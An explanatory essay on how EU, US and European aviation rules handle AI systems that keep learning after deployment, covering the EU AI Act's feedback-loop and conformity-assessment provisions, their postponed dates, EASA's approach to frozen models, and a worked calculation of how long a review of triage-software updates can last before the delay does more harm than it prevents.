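The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those for the emergency triage of patients. If such a system keeps learning in service, Article 15(4) requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs, and to take suitable measures against such feedback loops. Article 43(4) requires a new *conformity assessment*, a formal check against the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

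The law's wording on feedback loops fits false predictions of death that come true better than it fits correct warnings that mislead a retrained model, because a correct warning is harder to call biased. A hospital should look for both kinds of loop, whichever the law covers.

Neither provision applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, leaving the two provisions unchanged but postponing the main high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

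The amended Act gives some providers a reason to avoid updates. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt from the new requirements unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a private clinic's triage software has become less accurate with age, and a major correction would bring the whole product under the Act, its maker may be tempted to leave the old version in use. Continuous learning makes the rule harder to apply, because the software's behaviour can change a great deal while its basic design stays the same.

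### Learning in flight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for AI. Its first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, including those trained by supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

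Those categories don't determine whether a model may learn during a flight, since developers can use both methods before take-off and then freeze the model. EASA's early work apparently concentrated on models frozen this way. According to NASA slides from 2021, EASA's first guidelines targeted supervised, offline learning, meaning that training ends before the system enters service.

In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA expects developers to show that an AI system performs its function safely and reliably within stated operating conditions, and to monitor its performance. It also expects *configuration control*, which means knowing exactly which version is in use and managing every change to it. These demands are much easier to meet with a frozen model. If a model learned in flight, two aircraft could leave the factory with the same software and soon behave differently.

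When a controller adapts within seconds, as the X-15's did, nobody can approve each change. A regulator can approve only the rule for making changes and the limits on them. Approving these for the X-15 would have meant testing the controller over its full range of gains, including what happened when the control surfaces reached their limits.

The AI Act will affect aviation indirectly, because the European Union's amended aviation law requires the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 15(4) on feedback loops but not Article 43(4), which contains the exemption for changes fixed in advance, so that exemption does not automatically apply to aircraft.

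### Who approves a change

| | American medical devices | High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | European aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the plan for later changes | The FDA | The provider or an outside assessor, depending on the system | Detailed AI rules are still in preparation |
| Who releases a change that follows the plan | The manufacturer | The provider | No general exemption comes from the AI Act |
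| What a major unplanned change requires | Usually a new application | A new conformity assessment | Approval under aviation rules |
| Main evidence | Results that meet pass marks set in advance | Technical documents that describe the changes and show that the system meets the Act's requirements | Tests within stated conditions, monitoring and configuration control |

American and EU rules both let someone approve a set of changes once instead of reviewing each one. The outside check can be weaker in the EU, because providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. But a triage system that is also a medical device must go through the medical-device procedure, which often involves an outside assessor.

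The main argument against prior approval is that people can be harmed while a useful correction waits. Suppose that during an outbreak, the current triage assistant misses one emergency every two days that an updated version would catch. A 90-day review would then cost 45 missed emergencies. But without the review, a faulty update could do more harm than the delay. If the review catches every faulty update, it prevents more harm than it causes when

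q × H > (1 − q) × b × D

Here q is the chance that an update is faulty, H is the number of emergencies a faulty update would miss before someone stopped it, b is the number of missed emergencies a sound update would prevent per day, and D is the length of the review in days. With q = 10%, H = 90 and b = 0.5, the two sides are equal at 20 days. A longer review would do more harm than good on average. If the review caught only half of the faulty updates, the limit would be 10 days.

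A plan approved in advance can avoid most of this delay, but only for changes its writers foresaw. A recalibration for a rise in breathlessness might qualify, whereas a new question about a symptom nobody had seen before probably would not. While it waits for approval, the hospital can still protect callers by sending everyone with breathlessness to a nurse. If ten callers a day report it, the nurses take at most ten extra calls a day.
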